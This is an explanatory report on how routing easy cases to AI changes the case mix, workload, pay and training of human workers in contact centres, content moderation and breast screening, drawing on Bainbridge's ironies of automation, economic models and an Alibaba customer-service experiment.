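# What automation leaves for human workers when AI absorbs the easy cases

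## How easy cases are routed to AI and who gets the rest

Many services work through a queue of cases, such as customer questions, posts that may break a rule, or scans that may show a disease. Most of these cases are simple. Organisations increasingly let AI systems close the simple ones and leave the rest to employees. Contact centres use chatbots, social media companies use classifiers (programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule), and hospitals use image-reading software.

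Here, an *easy case* is one that the AI system is allowed to close without a person's decision, and the *remaining cases* are those that go to a person. Which cases count as easy depends on a threshold that somebody sets. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a 2023 simulation by Dahlblom in which the threshold was a risk score of 3, chosen in advance so that software would dismiss about half of all examinations.

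Taking out the easy cases changes a worker's *case mix*, the proportions of easy, hard, urgent or hostile cases in the day. Suppose a queue holds eight password resets and two fraud disputes, and a chatbot takes the resets. The worker's average case becomes much harder even though the disputes haven't changed, a result called the *selection effect*. A working day made up of the remaining cases could exhaust people, erode their skill and weaken the human check on the AI.

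### A bank query, a post and a mammogram

Suppose a bank customer notices that a shop has charged their card twice. The chatbot in the bank's app explains that a duplicate often disappears once the pending entry clears. That answer is enough for most people who ask, but this customer has already waited a week. The chatbot repeats the explanation, so the customer asks for a person and waits in a queue for an agent, who may or may not have the chat transcript. Either way, the agent's *handling time* (the time spent on the case, including notes) starts with someone who has already explained the problem without getting it solved.

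Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes how it sorts posts in *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (2024). Software checks each new Facebook post against the company's rules, and the answer is usually clear. When a violation is nearly certain, the software may remove the post by itself, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). Posts with an unclear tone, complicated language or images that depend on context go to people. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* adds that automation sends each of these posts to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge. The software also ranks them by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so moderators see the worst material first.

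Meta says this changed the mix of cases its reviewers see. They once spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them mild or clearly within the rules. Now they see more "severe, viral, nuanced, novel and complex content". Meta gives no figures for the shift, but says it trains the software on every decision a reviewer makes, so rulings on hard posts help the software decide similar posts later. Meta plans to have AI do more than 90% of review for some formats by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

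In Germany, two radiologists independently read each screening mammogram. If either finds something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 sites that added AI software to this process. The software marked 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal, and radiologists who chose to use it saw that tag in their worklist. Radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software showed no warning at first. If the radiologist judged one of these examinations clear, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

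### Sorting, escalation and closure

Three forms of routing run through these examples, and they hand people different kinds of work.

Sorting happens before people start work on the cases. In the Swedish trial MASAI, whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. At least one radiologist always read the images, as the trial's first author stresses in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). MASAI therefore had no easy cases as defined above, because the software decided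 only how many radiologists read each mammogram. The radiologists' case mix still shifted towards the riskiest examinations, since those took two readings each and the others took one.

In an *escalation*, the AI starts a case and then passes it to a person. Unlike sorting, escalation can make a case worse, because the customer has lost time and patience and may have acted on bad advice in the meantime. If agents find escalated cases harder, the selection effect, in which the AI keeps the easy cases, may be only part of the reason.

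*Closure* means the AI finishes the case, and a person sees it later only if someone appeals, complains or runs an audit. *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a product page from the vendor Sectra, describes a tool that reports and signs off normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and sends the rest to the worklist. On Meta's platforms, users can appeal after an automated removal. Meta reserves some decisions for people, including legally required reports to the police and final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* from March 2026.

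Breast screening programmes mostly do not let AI close cases on its own, though there is a clear argument for doing so. Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations that AI tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. But no radiologist could have caught a cancer in an examination that the software had wrongly tagged as normal.

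### What Bainbridge argued in 1983

The classic account of what automation leaves to people, *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), long predates these systems. It deals with industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out, but can remove only the work they know how to automate. The operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection for which the designer may have provided little support.

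Operators must still watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who is out of practice overshoots a new setting and swings around it, where a practised one would reach it in a few smooth actions. Lack of practice also makes faults harder to diagnose, because people recall best what they use often and only come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators on manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone summoned by an alarm has no time for that. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also raised the concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

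Monitoring an automated process is also hard, because even motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

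The paper's strongest claim is that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts more difficult. This goes beyond the selection effect, since it means that the same hard case becomes harder because the person handling it has lost practice and context.

Bainbridge's operator waits for rare emergencies, but a contact-centre agent whose chatbot handles the password resets deals with disputes all day and gets plenty of practice at them. The argument about fading skill therefore applies mainly to the work that the AI has taken over, and to trainees who used to learn by doing it. The argument about missing context fits an escalated chat very well, and the one about attention applies to anyone who audits cases that the AI has closed.

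### The restatement for generative AI

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) applied this line of thought to systems that write text and code. They gave four reasons why such systems can slow users down: users move from producing work to evaluating it, the tools rearrange familiar workflows, suggestions interrupt people, and automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. They called this last effect *task-complexity polarization*.

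Bainbridge argued that designers automate what is easy to automate, so people keep the hard tasks and must also monitor the machine. People also do not seem good at moving the effort they save to where they need it. In one study, air traffic controllers got software to help detect conflicts between aircraft, but their workload in demanding routine tasks such as radio communication did not fall. Pilots found that the autopilot relieved them in straight flight, when they had little to do, and added work during landing, when they had to reprogram it. The closest match to case routing comes from government offices, where automated decision systems often took only the easy assignments and left staff with harder, more fragmented work.

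Their evidence on generative AI is less direct. Most of it comes from programmers using early coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which help with a case without taking it away. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls this *augmentation*, where the AI supports a person who decides, and distinguishes it from *automation*, where the AI completes the task. The findings are also dated, because those assistants did poorly on medium and hard programming tasks, and today's systems complete many such tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it within one or two years. People still receive whatever an organisation will not let the AI close, but the kinds of cases that count as hard keep changing, and a worker's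 case mix can change again a few months after the last change.

### Burnout, deskilling and two kinds of oversight

*Burnout* is a work-related state that researchers usually measure with questionnaires in three parts: emotional exhaustion, detachment from the people one serves, and a low sense of accomplishment. These can change independently, which a single question about stress would miss. Irons and colleagues note that automating dull, repetitive tasks may make a job feel more meaningful, so an agent who no longer handles password resets could end the week more tired but also prouder of the work.

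*Deskilling* can mean that experienced people lose an ability because they stop practising it, or that newcomers never acquire it because they no longer get the cases they would have learned on. A study that follows experienced staff for a few months can detect only the first.

*Human oversight* also covers two jobs, deciding the cases that the AI passes on and checking the cases it has closed. In the German screening data, radiologists found about one cancer in every 160 examinations overall. The rate was about one in 70 among examinations without the normal tag and about one in 5,800 among those with it, not counting any cancers that the radiologists also missed. Someone deciding the remaining cases would therefore see cancer more than twice as often as before, while someone checking the closed cases could work for weeks without finding one, a situation Bainbridge thought people could not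 handle.

### Three claims and what could support them

People often conflate three claims about this subject: that the remaining cases are harder on average than the ones workers used to get, that each hour of work is harder, and that the work harms workers through burnout or lost skill.

The German reading times show why the second claim does not follow from the first. In the group with AI support, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on an examination with the normal tag and 67 seconds on one without it. At those speeds, one radiologist needs about 84 minutes for 100 examinations. Without the tagged ones, the average examination takes a third longer, but the whole batch takes about 45 minutes. (The tag itself may have made people read faster, so the true gap in difficulty could be smaller.) Whether the radiologist's hour gets harder depends on what the employer does with the other 39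 minutes, which could go to breaks, training, other patients or more of the difficult scans. Staffing also matters. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, though Meta disputes that its moderation is failing. A harder hour does not have to injure anyone, because support, pay, control over the work and time to recover also affect whether workers are harmed.

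Different kinds of evidence bear on different claims. Theory can identify the conditions under which cases or hours should get harder, but not how much harder. Field experiments, such as one at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, can show that a change in routing caused a change in handling time or customer ratings, though few run long enough to detect burnout. In laboratory and reader studies, researchers can set the case mix exactly and count the errors, but the volunteers have less at stake than they would at work. Operating records cover real work at full scale and are most useful for testing the second claim, although staffing and policy often change in the same months as the AI. Before-and-after studies test skill directly, but a change in the patients or customers can look like a loss of skill. Surveys can measure all three parts of burnout, usually at one moment and only among people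 who have not yet quit. Interviews and court cases show how harm happens and how severe it can be, but not how common it is. Tests of remedies provide indirect evidence. If giving moderators a calmer mix of posts reduces their exhaustion, the mix was probably part of the cause.

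## What theory predicts for workload, pay and training

### A contact centre before and after a chatbot

Invented numbers are enough to separate the three claims. Suppose a contact centre receives 1,000 contacts. Of these, 600 are simple and take an agent 4 minutes each, and 400 are hard and take 12 minutes. That makes 7,200 minutes of work, enough to fill 15 eight-hour shifts if the agents never sit idle. The company then installs a chatbot, which closes 480 of the simple contacts and 20 of the hard ones. Agents receive the other 500. ("Simple" and "hard" here describe how long an agent needs. All 500 contacts that the chatbot closes are easy cases in the sense defined earlier, including the 20 that would have taken an agent 12 minutes.)

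| | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts reaching agents | 1,000 | 500 |
| Agents' working time | 7,200 minutes | 5,040 minutes |
| Mean handling time | 7.2 minutes | 10.1 minutes |
| Share of working time spent on hard contacts | 67% | 90% |
| Share of contacts that are abusive | 11% | 16.4% |
| Abusive contacts per fully occupied shift | 7.3 | 7.8 |

The chatbot has taken half of the contacts but only 30% of the work, because it mostly took short ones. Mean handling time for the remaining contacts is up by 40%. This rise is entirely due to the selection effect, as no individual contact has become harder.

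A manager who hears that contacts have halved may halve the staff. That leaves 7.5 shifts to do 10.5 shifts' worth of work, so each agent has more than 11 hours of contacts to handle in an eight-hour day. If the manager kept all 15 shifts instead, each agent would have about 2 hours and 24 minutes a day without contacts.

If the manager correctly schedules 10.5 shifts, agents are as busy as before, but with harder work. They used to spend 2 hours and 40 minutes of each shift on simple contacts, scattered between the hard ones, and now they spend 46 minutes. If they were using the simple contacts to recover, which this calculation can't show, they have lost most of their recovery time.

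### Abuse per contact and abuse per shift

The last two rows of the table assume that customers are abusive in 5% of simple contacts and 20% of hard ones. On that assumption, 110 of 1,000 contacts are abusive before the chatbot and 82 of 500 afterwards, so the abusive share rises by about half. But agents now handle about 48 contacts in a shift instead of 67, so the number of abusive contacts per shift hardly changes.

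This is because hard contacts take three times as long as simple ones. An agent handling only simple contacts would get through 120 in a shift, 6 of them abusive, while an agent handling only hard contacts would get through 40, 8 of them abusive. Any mixture would produce between 6 and 8 abusive contacts, so selection alone cannot push the number above 8. If customers were abusive in 15% of hard contacts instead of 20%, both kinds of shift would contain 6 abusive contacts. Removing simple contacts would then raise the abusive share but not the number per shift.

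The result is somewhat worse when measured in minutes. If abusive contacts last as long as other contacts of the same type, the time workers spend with abusive customers rises from 72 to 89 minutes per shift, because more of the abuse now comes in 12-minute contacts.

The chatbot may also anger customers by making them repeat themselves and wait. If this raises the abusive share of the contacts that reach agents by half, to 24.6%, an agent gets 11.7 abusive contacts in a shift, well above the maximum of 8 that selection alone could produce. The whole contact centre gets 123, more than the 110 it got when it handled twice as many contacts.

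The selection effect and the anger caused by a bad chatbot are separate mechanisms that call for different remedies. Letting customers reach a person sooner could prevent the anger without changing which cases the chatbot closes. Handing some simple contacts back to agents would lower the share of hard cases they handle, but it wouldn't calm a customer who has just spent 20 minutes struggling with the chatbot. A company could tell the two mechanisms apart in its own records by comparing the rate of abuse within one type of case, such as fraud disputes, before and after the chatbot was introduced. Selection leaves that rate unchanged, while a chatbot that angers people raises it.

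### When closing most cases saves no labour

In the example the chatbot still saves 30% of the work. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, sets out the general condition under which AI can close most cases and save nothing. Canale's subject is the series of legal, security and technical reviews that a large company carries out before it buys or builds software, but the accounting applies to any queue. It compares the human hours that a fixed number of cases needs after automation with the hours it needed before:

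ratio = φη + (1 − φ)μ + r + b

Here φ (phi) is the share of the original working time that went on the cases people still handle. η (eta) is the time those cases take now divided by the time they took before, so 1.5 means they take 50% longer. μ (mu) is the time people spend reviewing the cases the AI closes, as a fraction of the time they used to spend handling them. The terms r and b are the hours spent correcting errors and maintaining the system, each as a share of the original hours. The full version also allows for maintenance before automation. Automation saves labour only if the ratio is below 1.

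The proportion of cases that the AI closes does not appear in this formula. It matters only through φ, which Canale breaks down further:

φ = q + Cov(T, e(T)) / h₀

In this equation, q is the share of cases that people keep, T is a case's original handling time, e(T) is the chance that a case of that length goes to a person, and h₀ is the mean handling time. The covariance represents the selection effect and is positive when longer cases are more likely to go to people. In the contact centre, people keep half of the contacts but 70% of the work, and the covariance term accounts for the extra 20 percentage points.

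With φ at 0.7 and no reviewing, errors or maintenance, the ratio reaches 1 when η is about 1.43. This means that if the remaining contacts take 43% longer than the same contacts used to, the chatbot closes half of all contacts but saves no labour. Mean handling time would then be 14.4 minutes. Reading a transcript, hearing the story again and undoing bad advice could plausibly account for some of that increase. If staff also review each closed contact for a tenth of its old handling time, and maintenance takes 5% of the original hours, the saving disappears once the remaining contacts take 31% longer.

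Canale gives several illustrations, all with made-up figures. In one, people keep 20% of cases, which used to take twice as long as the average case and now take 50% longer than they did. These cases use 60% of the hours the organisation spent before automation. In another, an organisation with the equivalent of 140 full-time reviewers automates about 77% of its cases. With the same routing but four different sets of assumptions about effort, checking, corrections and maintenance, it needs about 44, 85, 89 or 169 reviewers.

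The number of cases also matters, because maintenance work doesn't fall when there are fewer of them. One of Canale's hypothetical review routes gets five cases a month and needs 174 hours of human work after automation, up from 120 before. With 95 cases a month, the same route would need 7% less work than it did before automation. A system that saves time in a large hospital department could therefore add work in a small one.

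These calculations provide no evidence that any real system saves or wastes labour. They also count an hour of fraud disputes as equal to an hour of password resets, so they don't show whether the work has become harder. They are useful mainly for checking claims such as "our AI resolves 80% of queries", which give very little information about the work left over.

### When hard cases do not concentrate

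The covariance can also be zero. If the chatbot had closed 300 simple and 200 hard contacts, half of each, contacts and work would both have fallen by 50%, and the mean contact would still take 7.2 minutes. If the chatbot were better at long cases than short ones, the agents' average case would get easier. The German screening data from the previous section fit the usual assumption, since radiologists took longer over examinations that lacked the normal tag, but the same pattern may not hold elsewhere.

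One reason is that AI systems do not find the same things hard as people do. Margondai and colleagues describe the boundary of AI ability as jagged, citing evidence that includes ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. People succeeded in 62% of more than 13,000 attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. The same year, an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An organisation that routed both kinds of problem by AI ability would have kept the two-minute puzzles for its staff and given the olympiad problems to AI. Such gaps may not last, and Margondai and colleagues note that several earlier human advantages narrowed or closed while they were writing. Still, the cases left to a worker at any given time may include some that are easy for a person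 but that the AI cannot solve.

Organisations also assign work for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm whose product requires a sequence of steps. The firm lets AI run several neighbouring steps in a chain and checks only the result, ending the chain when the probability of success gets too low. A step may therefore go to the AI because of where it sits in the sequence. The firm also leaves some very light work to people, because they can finish some chains of steps in less time than it takes to check the AI's version.

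Legal rules, random audits and customers who insist on a human have a similar effect, since they send cases to workers regardless of difficulty. The selection effect is strongest where an organisation routes cases by the AI's confidence and the AI tends to be less confident about cases that take people more effort. Contact centres and chest X-rays probably come close to this. Content moderation is less clear, because a classifier can struggle with a post that is easy to judge for a person who gets the joke.

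### Harder work and higher pay

If the remaining work is harder, economists would expect it to pay more, at least under certain conditions. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, gave an early version of this idea that did not involve AI. When it is costly to match a problem with someone who can solve it, the natural solution is a hierarchy in which production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and specialised problem solvers take the exceptional or harder ones. If a chatbot takes over the bottom layer, the agents who used to work there become the specialists.

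The analogy with Garicano's hierarchy holds only up to a point. His specialists have acquired the knowledge their position requires, whereas an agent whose chatbot took over password resets last month is left with the harder cases whether or not they have that knowledge. The hierarchy also works only if the bottom layer identifies the problems it cannot solve and passes them up promptly, which a chatbot fails to do when it repeats the same explanation to a customer who has already waited a week.

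Later work in this tradition distinguishes AI that can work autonomously from AI that cannot. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, summarises joint research with Eduard Talamàs in which autonomous AI mostly benefits the most knowledgeable workers and non-autonomous AI mostly benefits the least knowledgeable. A tool that suggests replies to a new agent is non-autonomous. AI that closes cases without a person is autonomous, so an agent with deep knowledge of the bank's systems should gain from it and a beginner should not.

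*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers the most developed account of pay and tests it on data. Its model assumes that a worker can do every task up to some level of expertise and none above it, and that anyone who holds a job must be able to do all of its tasks that machines have not taken. It also assumes that automation takes the tasks requiring the least expertise first. Under these assumptions, when automation removes the simpler tasks in a job, the people who can do the rest become more valuable and their pay rises. When automation reaches the job's most expert task, the barrier to entry disappears, newcomers arrive and pay drops abruptly.

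Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the difference. Computers took over routine work from both. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost more of their expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation similarly automated taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

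Autor and Thompson tested this across 303 occupations, using the words in official job descriptions to measure how expert each task is. A rare word that belongs to one field, such as "conduit", suggests specialised knowledge, because the writer would need a long explanation to avoid it. They then compared the tasks described in 1977 with those described in 2018. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers relative to others, and those that lost expert tasks tended to do the reverse.

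The measure is clever but rough. "Mop" looks like an expert word because it is uncommon in print, while "devises procedures for physical testing of materials", a physicist's task, looks ordinary. Autor and Thompson corrected for some of this with a list of words that American nine- and ten-year-olds know. They also acknowledge another possible reason why employment falls in jobs that become more expert, which is that higher productivity may satisfy the demand for that work. The data end in 2018, before current AI systems existed.

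The larger problem for workers who handle the remaining cases is that this theory defines "expert" work, which pays more, as work few people can do. Untangling a disputed payment may qualify, but staying polite while a customer shouts probably does not. Autor and Thompson list greeting customers among the tasks that almost anyone can do. *Emotional labour*, managing one's displayed feelings as part of the job, can be exhausting even when many people are able to do it. The same applies to a moderator whose remaining posts are more gruesome but no more technical. The theory doesn't predict a raise for these workers, though an employer might still offer one to stop them leaving.

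Employers can also change which tasks they group into a job. Autor and Thompson take this grouping as given, but a contact centre might send all its disputes to one specialist team or give every agent some sales work. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that when researchers ignore such redesign and predict outcomes from a job's exposure to AI alone, they can overestimate or underestimate the effect on workers.

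### Whether saved time goes to the hard cases

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a hopeful result from different assumptions. An O-ring is the kind of rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and economists use the name for work in which one bad part spoils the whole. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas) gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. In such jobs, the quality of the result depends on the qualities of the separate tasks multiplied together.

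Suppose that to resolve a dispute, an agent must find the right records and then explain the outcome clearly, and does each properly 80% of the time. Both go right in 64% of cases. Software that finds the right records 95% of the time raises this to 76%. If the agent also uses the saved time to prepare better explanations, and 90% of them succeed, the figure rises to 85.5%. This second gain, which Gans and Goldfarb call *focus*, comes from spreading a fixed amount of time over fewer tasks. Workers' income can rise under partial automation because automation raises the value of the tasks that still limit the result.

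*Automation Enables Specialization* reports some field evidence that people put more effort into their remaining tasks when a machine takes one over. The experiment rotated supermarket cashiers between their normal job, in which they scan goods and collect payment, and a redesigned job in which a machine did one of these tasks. In the normal job, cashiers who scanned faster took longer to collect payment, which suggests that effort on one task made the other harder.

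The O-ring model applies better to AI that does part of a case than to AI that closes whole cases. A chatbot that resets someone's password does not improve an agent's work on an unrelated fraud dispute. It only saves the agent time, and the agent benefits only if the employer does not immediately fill that time with another dispute. The model also assumes that minutes of work are interchangeable. A cashier may well scan better without having to handle payments, but that does not mean an agent works best in the seventh consecutive hour of disputes.

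Two other models allow that workers may care which tasks they do. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* starts from the observation that people sometimes enjoy productive tasks and put unpaid time into them. Payroll records don't capture this enjoyment, so two jobs that look the same on paper can differ in what they are like to do. An agent who liked the quick, grateful callers might lose that enjoyment when AI takes those calls. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, considers people who keep their jobs but find less meaning in them because a machine could do the work. Employers pay for that loss if wages adjust fully, but workers bear some of it if wages adjust only partly. Partial adjustment seems closer to the situation at most contact centres and moderation contractors, where individual workers have little bargaining power, so workers there could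 suffer harm that higher pay does not offset.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on automation from the journal *Human Factors*. It finds that higher levels of automation reduce perceived workload, but also make people less aware of what is going on and more likely to miss failures. Over the long run, people can lose their knowledge of the process. Many of the underlying studies involve people supervising a machine, as in a cockpit or a power plant, whose workload falls because the machine has taken over some of their work. The workload finding may not transfer to contact centres, which can fill the time automation frees with more cases from the queue.

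### A redesign of British civil service jobs

Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, explored what the UK Civil Service could do with the time freed by AI if it deliberately redesigned jobs. They extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job advertisements and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. Most of the variation was between tasks within the same job. Profession and grade together explained only 4% of the variation, so two people with the same title can lose very different parts of their work.

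The researchers then asked a language model to redesign 10,000 roles, without showing it the exposure estimates. In the redesigned roles, administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time and assurance (checking and review) rose from 8.7% to 14.5%, each a change of about two hours in a 37-hour week. The model mostly replaced automatable tasks with reviewing the AI's output, and it put the time saved mainly into routine reporting and monitoring. It did not consistently move people towards work that AI is bad at, and the new roles were about as exposed to automation as the old ones.

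Much of the freed time went to watching a system that is usually right, rather than to bottlenecks as the O-ring model predicts or to a queue of harder cases as in the contact-centre example. Bainbridge thought people could not sustain this kind of monitoring. Ledingham and colleagues cite Robert Karasek, who in 1979 proposed reducing mental strain by giving workers more say over how they do their jobs, but routine monitoring offers little such say.

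A language model wrote these proposals, and no department has carried them out. A model that has learned from ordinary management documents may reproduce the habits in them, and a different instruction could have produced a different plan. The exercise is better evidence of what happens when nobody decides what people's time is for than of what will happen in the Civil Service.

Ledingham and colleagues also required the model to reduce headcount in 80 whole teams. It merged overlapping roles, which cut the number of distinct roles by 17.7% and headcount by 6.4%. The posts it removed were in junior and middle grades. Actual recruitment shows a related pattern. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, jobs with AI exposure one standard deviation higher had about 10% fewer advertisements, though the researchers do not claim that AI caused this. A team with fewer juniors may run well for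 years before anyone notices that it is no longer developing senior staff.

### Who pays for training when AI does the junior work

Training was hard to finance even before AI. Skills such as reading contracts are useful to many employers, so a firm that pays to teach them may lose the trainee to a rival. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem, and Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes the usual solution, which is for junior employees to earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts. That income pays for the training before the associate is in a position to leave.

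Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, modelled what happens when AI can do the menial work, such as reviewing contracts, that juniors exchange for training. They assume that juniors make this exchange because they have no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later. In the model, a junior must now know more than the AI to be worth anything to the firm. AI may also let a fully trained person produce more than before.

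The result depends on the *expertise leverage ratio*, which is the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose the AI does work equivalent to just under 10 cases a day, so a novice must handle 10, and a trained worker handles 30. The ratio is 3, so the guarantee holds. If a better AI raises the number a novice must handle to 15 while the trained worker stays at 30, the ratio falls to 2 and the guarantee no longer holds. If the better AI also raises the trained worker's output to 45, the ratio returns to 3.

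Below the threshold, the senior has less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) gives the example of a law firm. Junior associates start on more advanced work and bill more for it, but they finish learning sooner, so the partners earn less from them over the apprenticeship. If AI keeps improving without raising the ceiling on expertise, firms may stop training people altogether. Rayo suggests that graduates could repay their employer by accepting lower pay for longer, that governments could subsidise training, or that universities could bring students past the AI's level before they start work.

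The assumptions suit a law firm. They fit a contact centre less well, since training there is usually short and the employer can recover its cost quickly. In medicine, governments and hospitals often pay for specialist training, so trainee radiologists don't rely only on routine scans to fund their supervision. The scans still matter as practice, but that is a separate mechanism, closer to the one in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, workers acquire skill through the tasks they perform, so automation changes how they become managers.

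In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill. Novices would pay to work under the best experts, but they have no savings, cannot borrow against their knowledge, and cannot accept a wage below zero. They can offer only their labour in exchange for this training, and automation does damage by making that labour less useful.

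Suppose the best expert in a field used to take on ten novices and, with better software, needs only six. The other four find work with a weaker expert, who can now afford to hire. The number of entry-level jobs stays the same, and output rises at once. But the next generation has six people trained to the highest standard instead of ten, and each of them passes that training on to fewer people. Growth can slow and total welfare can fall, and statistics on entry-level employment would not show the problem.

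Ide also describes an opposite effect. If AI cuts the time experts spend supervising each piece of work, the best experts can run more projects and take on more novices in total. A consultant radiologist with good software might supervise eight trainees instead of five. In early evidence from occupations exposed to AI, junior workers have fared worse than senior ones, which Ide thinks fits displacement better than this expansion. But there is little direct evidence on whether AI moves novices from better to worse mentors.

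The most doubtful assumption is that a novice who works beside an expert acquires the expert's skill. In the basic model, every routine task gives the novice the same access to the expert's knowledge, and Ide relaxes this only in extensions. A trainee who reads a hundred normal scans beside an expert radiologist may learn a lot about what normal looks like, or very little because the radiologist is busy. How much automating those scans would harm training depends on how much the trainee learns from them.

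In Ide's model, machines do every task they can. A real organisation could reserve some of those tasks for people. In the contact-centre example, sending 100 of the 480 simple contacts to trainees would use 400 minutes of working time, less than one of the four and a half shifts the chatbot saved. The difficulty, as Becker identified, is that the company pays for those minutes but the trainee can take the skill to another employer.

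## Field experiments in customer service

According to the theory, harder remaining cases need not make the job harder, because a lot depends on what happens to the time the AI saves. Contact centres are a good place to test this because a company can give a system to a random selection of its agents, and its software already records how long each chat lasts, how the customer rates it and whether they come back. In some of these experiments the AI took over part of the agents' work, while in others it only suggested replies and a person still handled every case.

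### Alibaba's test in August 2024

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the most direct test, an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace. Taobao's customer service workers are remote gig workers who answer customers by text, usually about three at a time. Alibaba pays them per chat, with a bonus that depends on quality. An older chatbot that follows fixed rules tries to answer each enquiry first, so even before the experiment, workers received only the enquiries it had not resolved.

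In May 2024 Alibaba built an *agentic* system, which uses a language model to hold the conversation and carry out the steps of a solution by itself. Chats about standard issues, often payment questions, were eligible for the system. From 15 to 31 August, Alibaba gave it to 302 randomly chosen workers and withheld it from 345 others. Workers with the system watched the AI's chats through a separate interface and took over when monitoring software alerted them or when they thought it necessary. They answered all other chats themselves, while the control group answered every chat. The data include two weeks of earlier records for comparison and cover 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 (5.8%) were eligible. The eligible chats count as easy cases in the sense defined earlier, because the AI could finish one without any decision by the worker responsible.

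Chats were 3.2% shorter overall than in the control group, with no clear change in ratings or in the share of customers who returned with the same issue within seven days. Eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Workers were 1.8% faster than the control group on the chats they still handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.091 points higher.

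### Slightly better service on the other chats

This last result counts against the most pessimistic prediction, that people who have to watch an AI and step in when it fails will do worse at everything else. The gains are small, though. On a chat of nearly eight minutes, 1.8% is about 8 seconds, and 0.091 points is about a twentieth of the standard deviation of customer ratings.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to attention. With the AI, workers switched away from their chats slightly less often and spent about 6 fewer seconds per chat on other customers, out of an average of 213. This resembles the focus effect in Gans and Goldfarb's model, where a worker who no longer has to do one task does the others better.

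Alibaba's way of counting work probably helped. A chat the AI ran still took up a place in the worker's queue and earned the worker money, and the number of chats open at once did not change. Workers therefore kept the time the AI saved, which they might not if a chatbot closed cases before they reached the contact centre. The experiment shows that workers can benefit when a few of their chats need little attention, but it provides much less evidence about agents who get one dispute after another.

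Pay may also have contributed. According to Wang and colleagues, the quality bonus applied to ineligible chats, while workers were paid by volume for eligible chats, whether the worker or the AI finished them. Workers who wanted the bonus therefore had a reason to concentrate on the ineligible chats, and those with the AI could leave the eligible ones to it.

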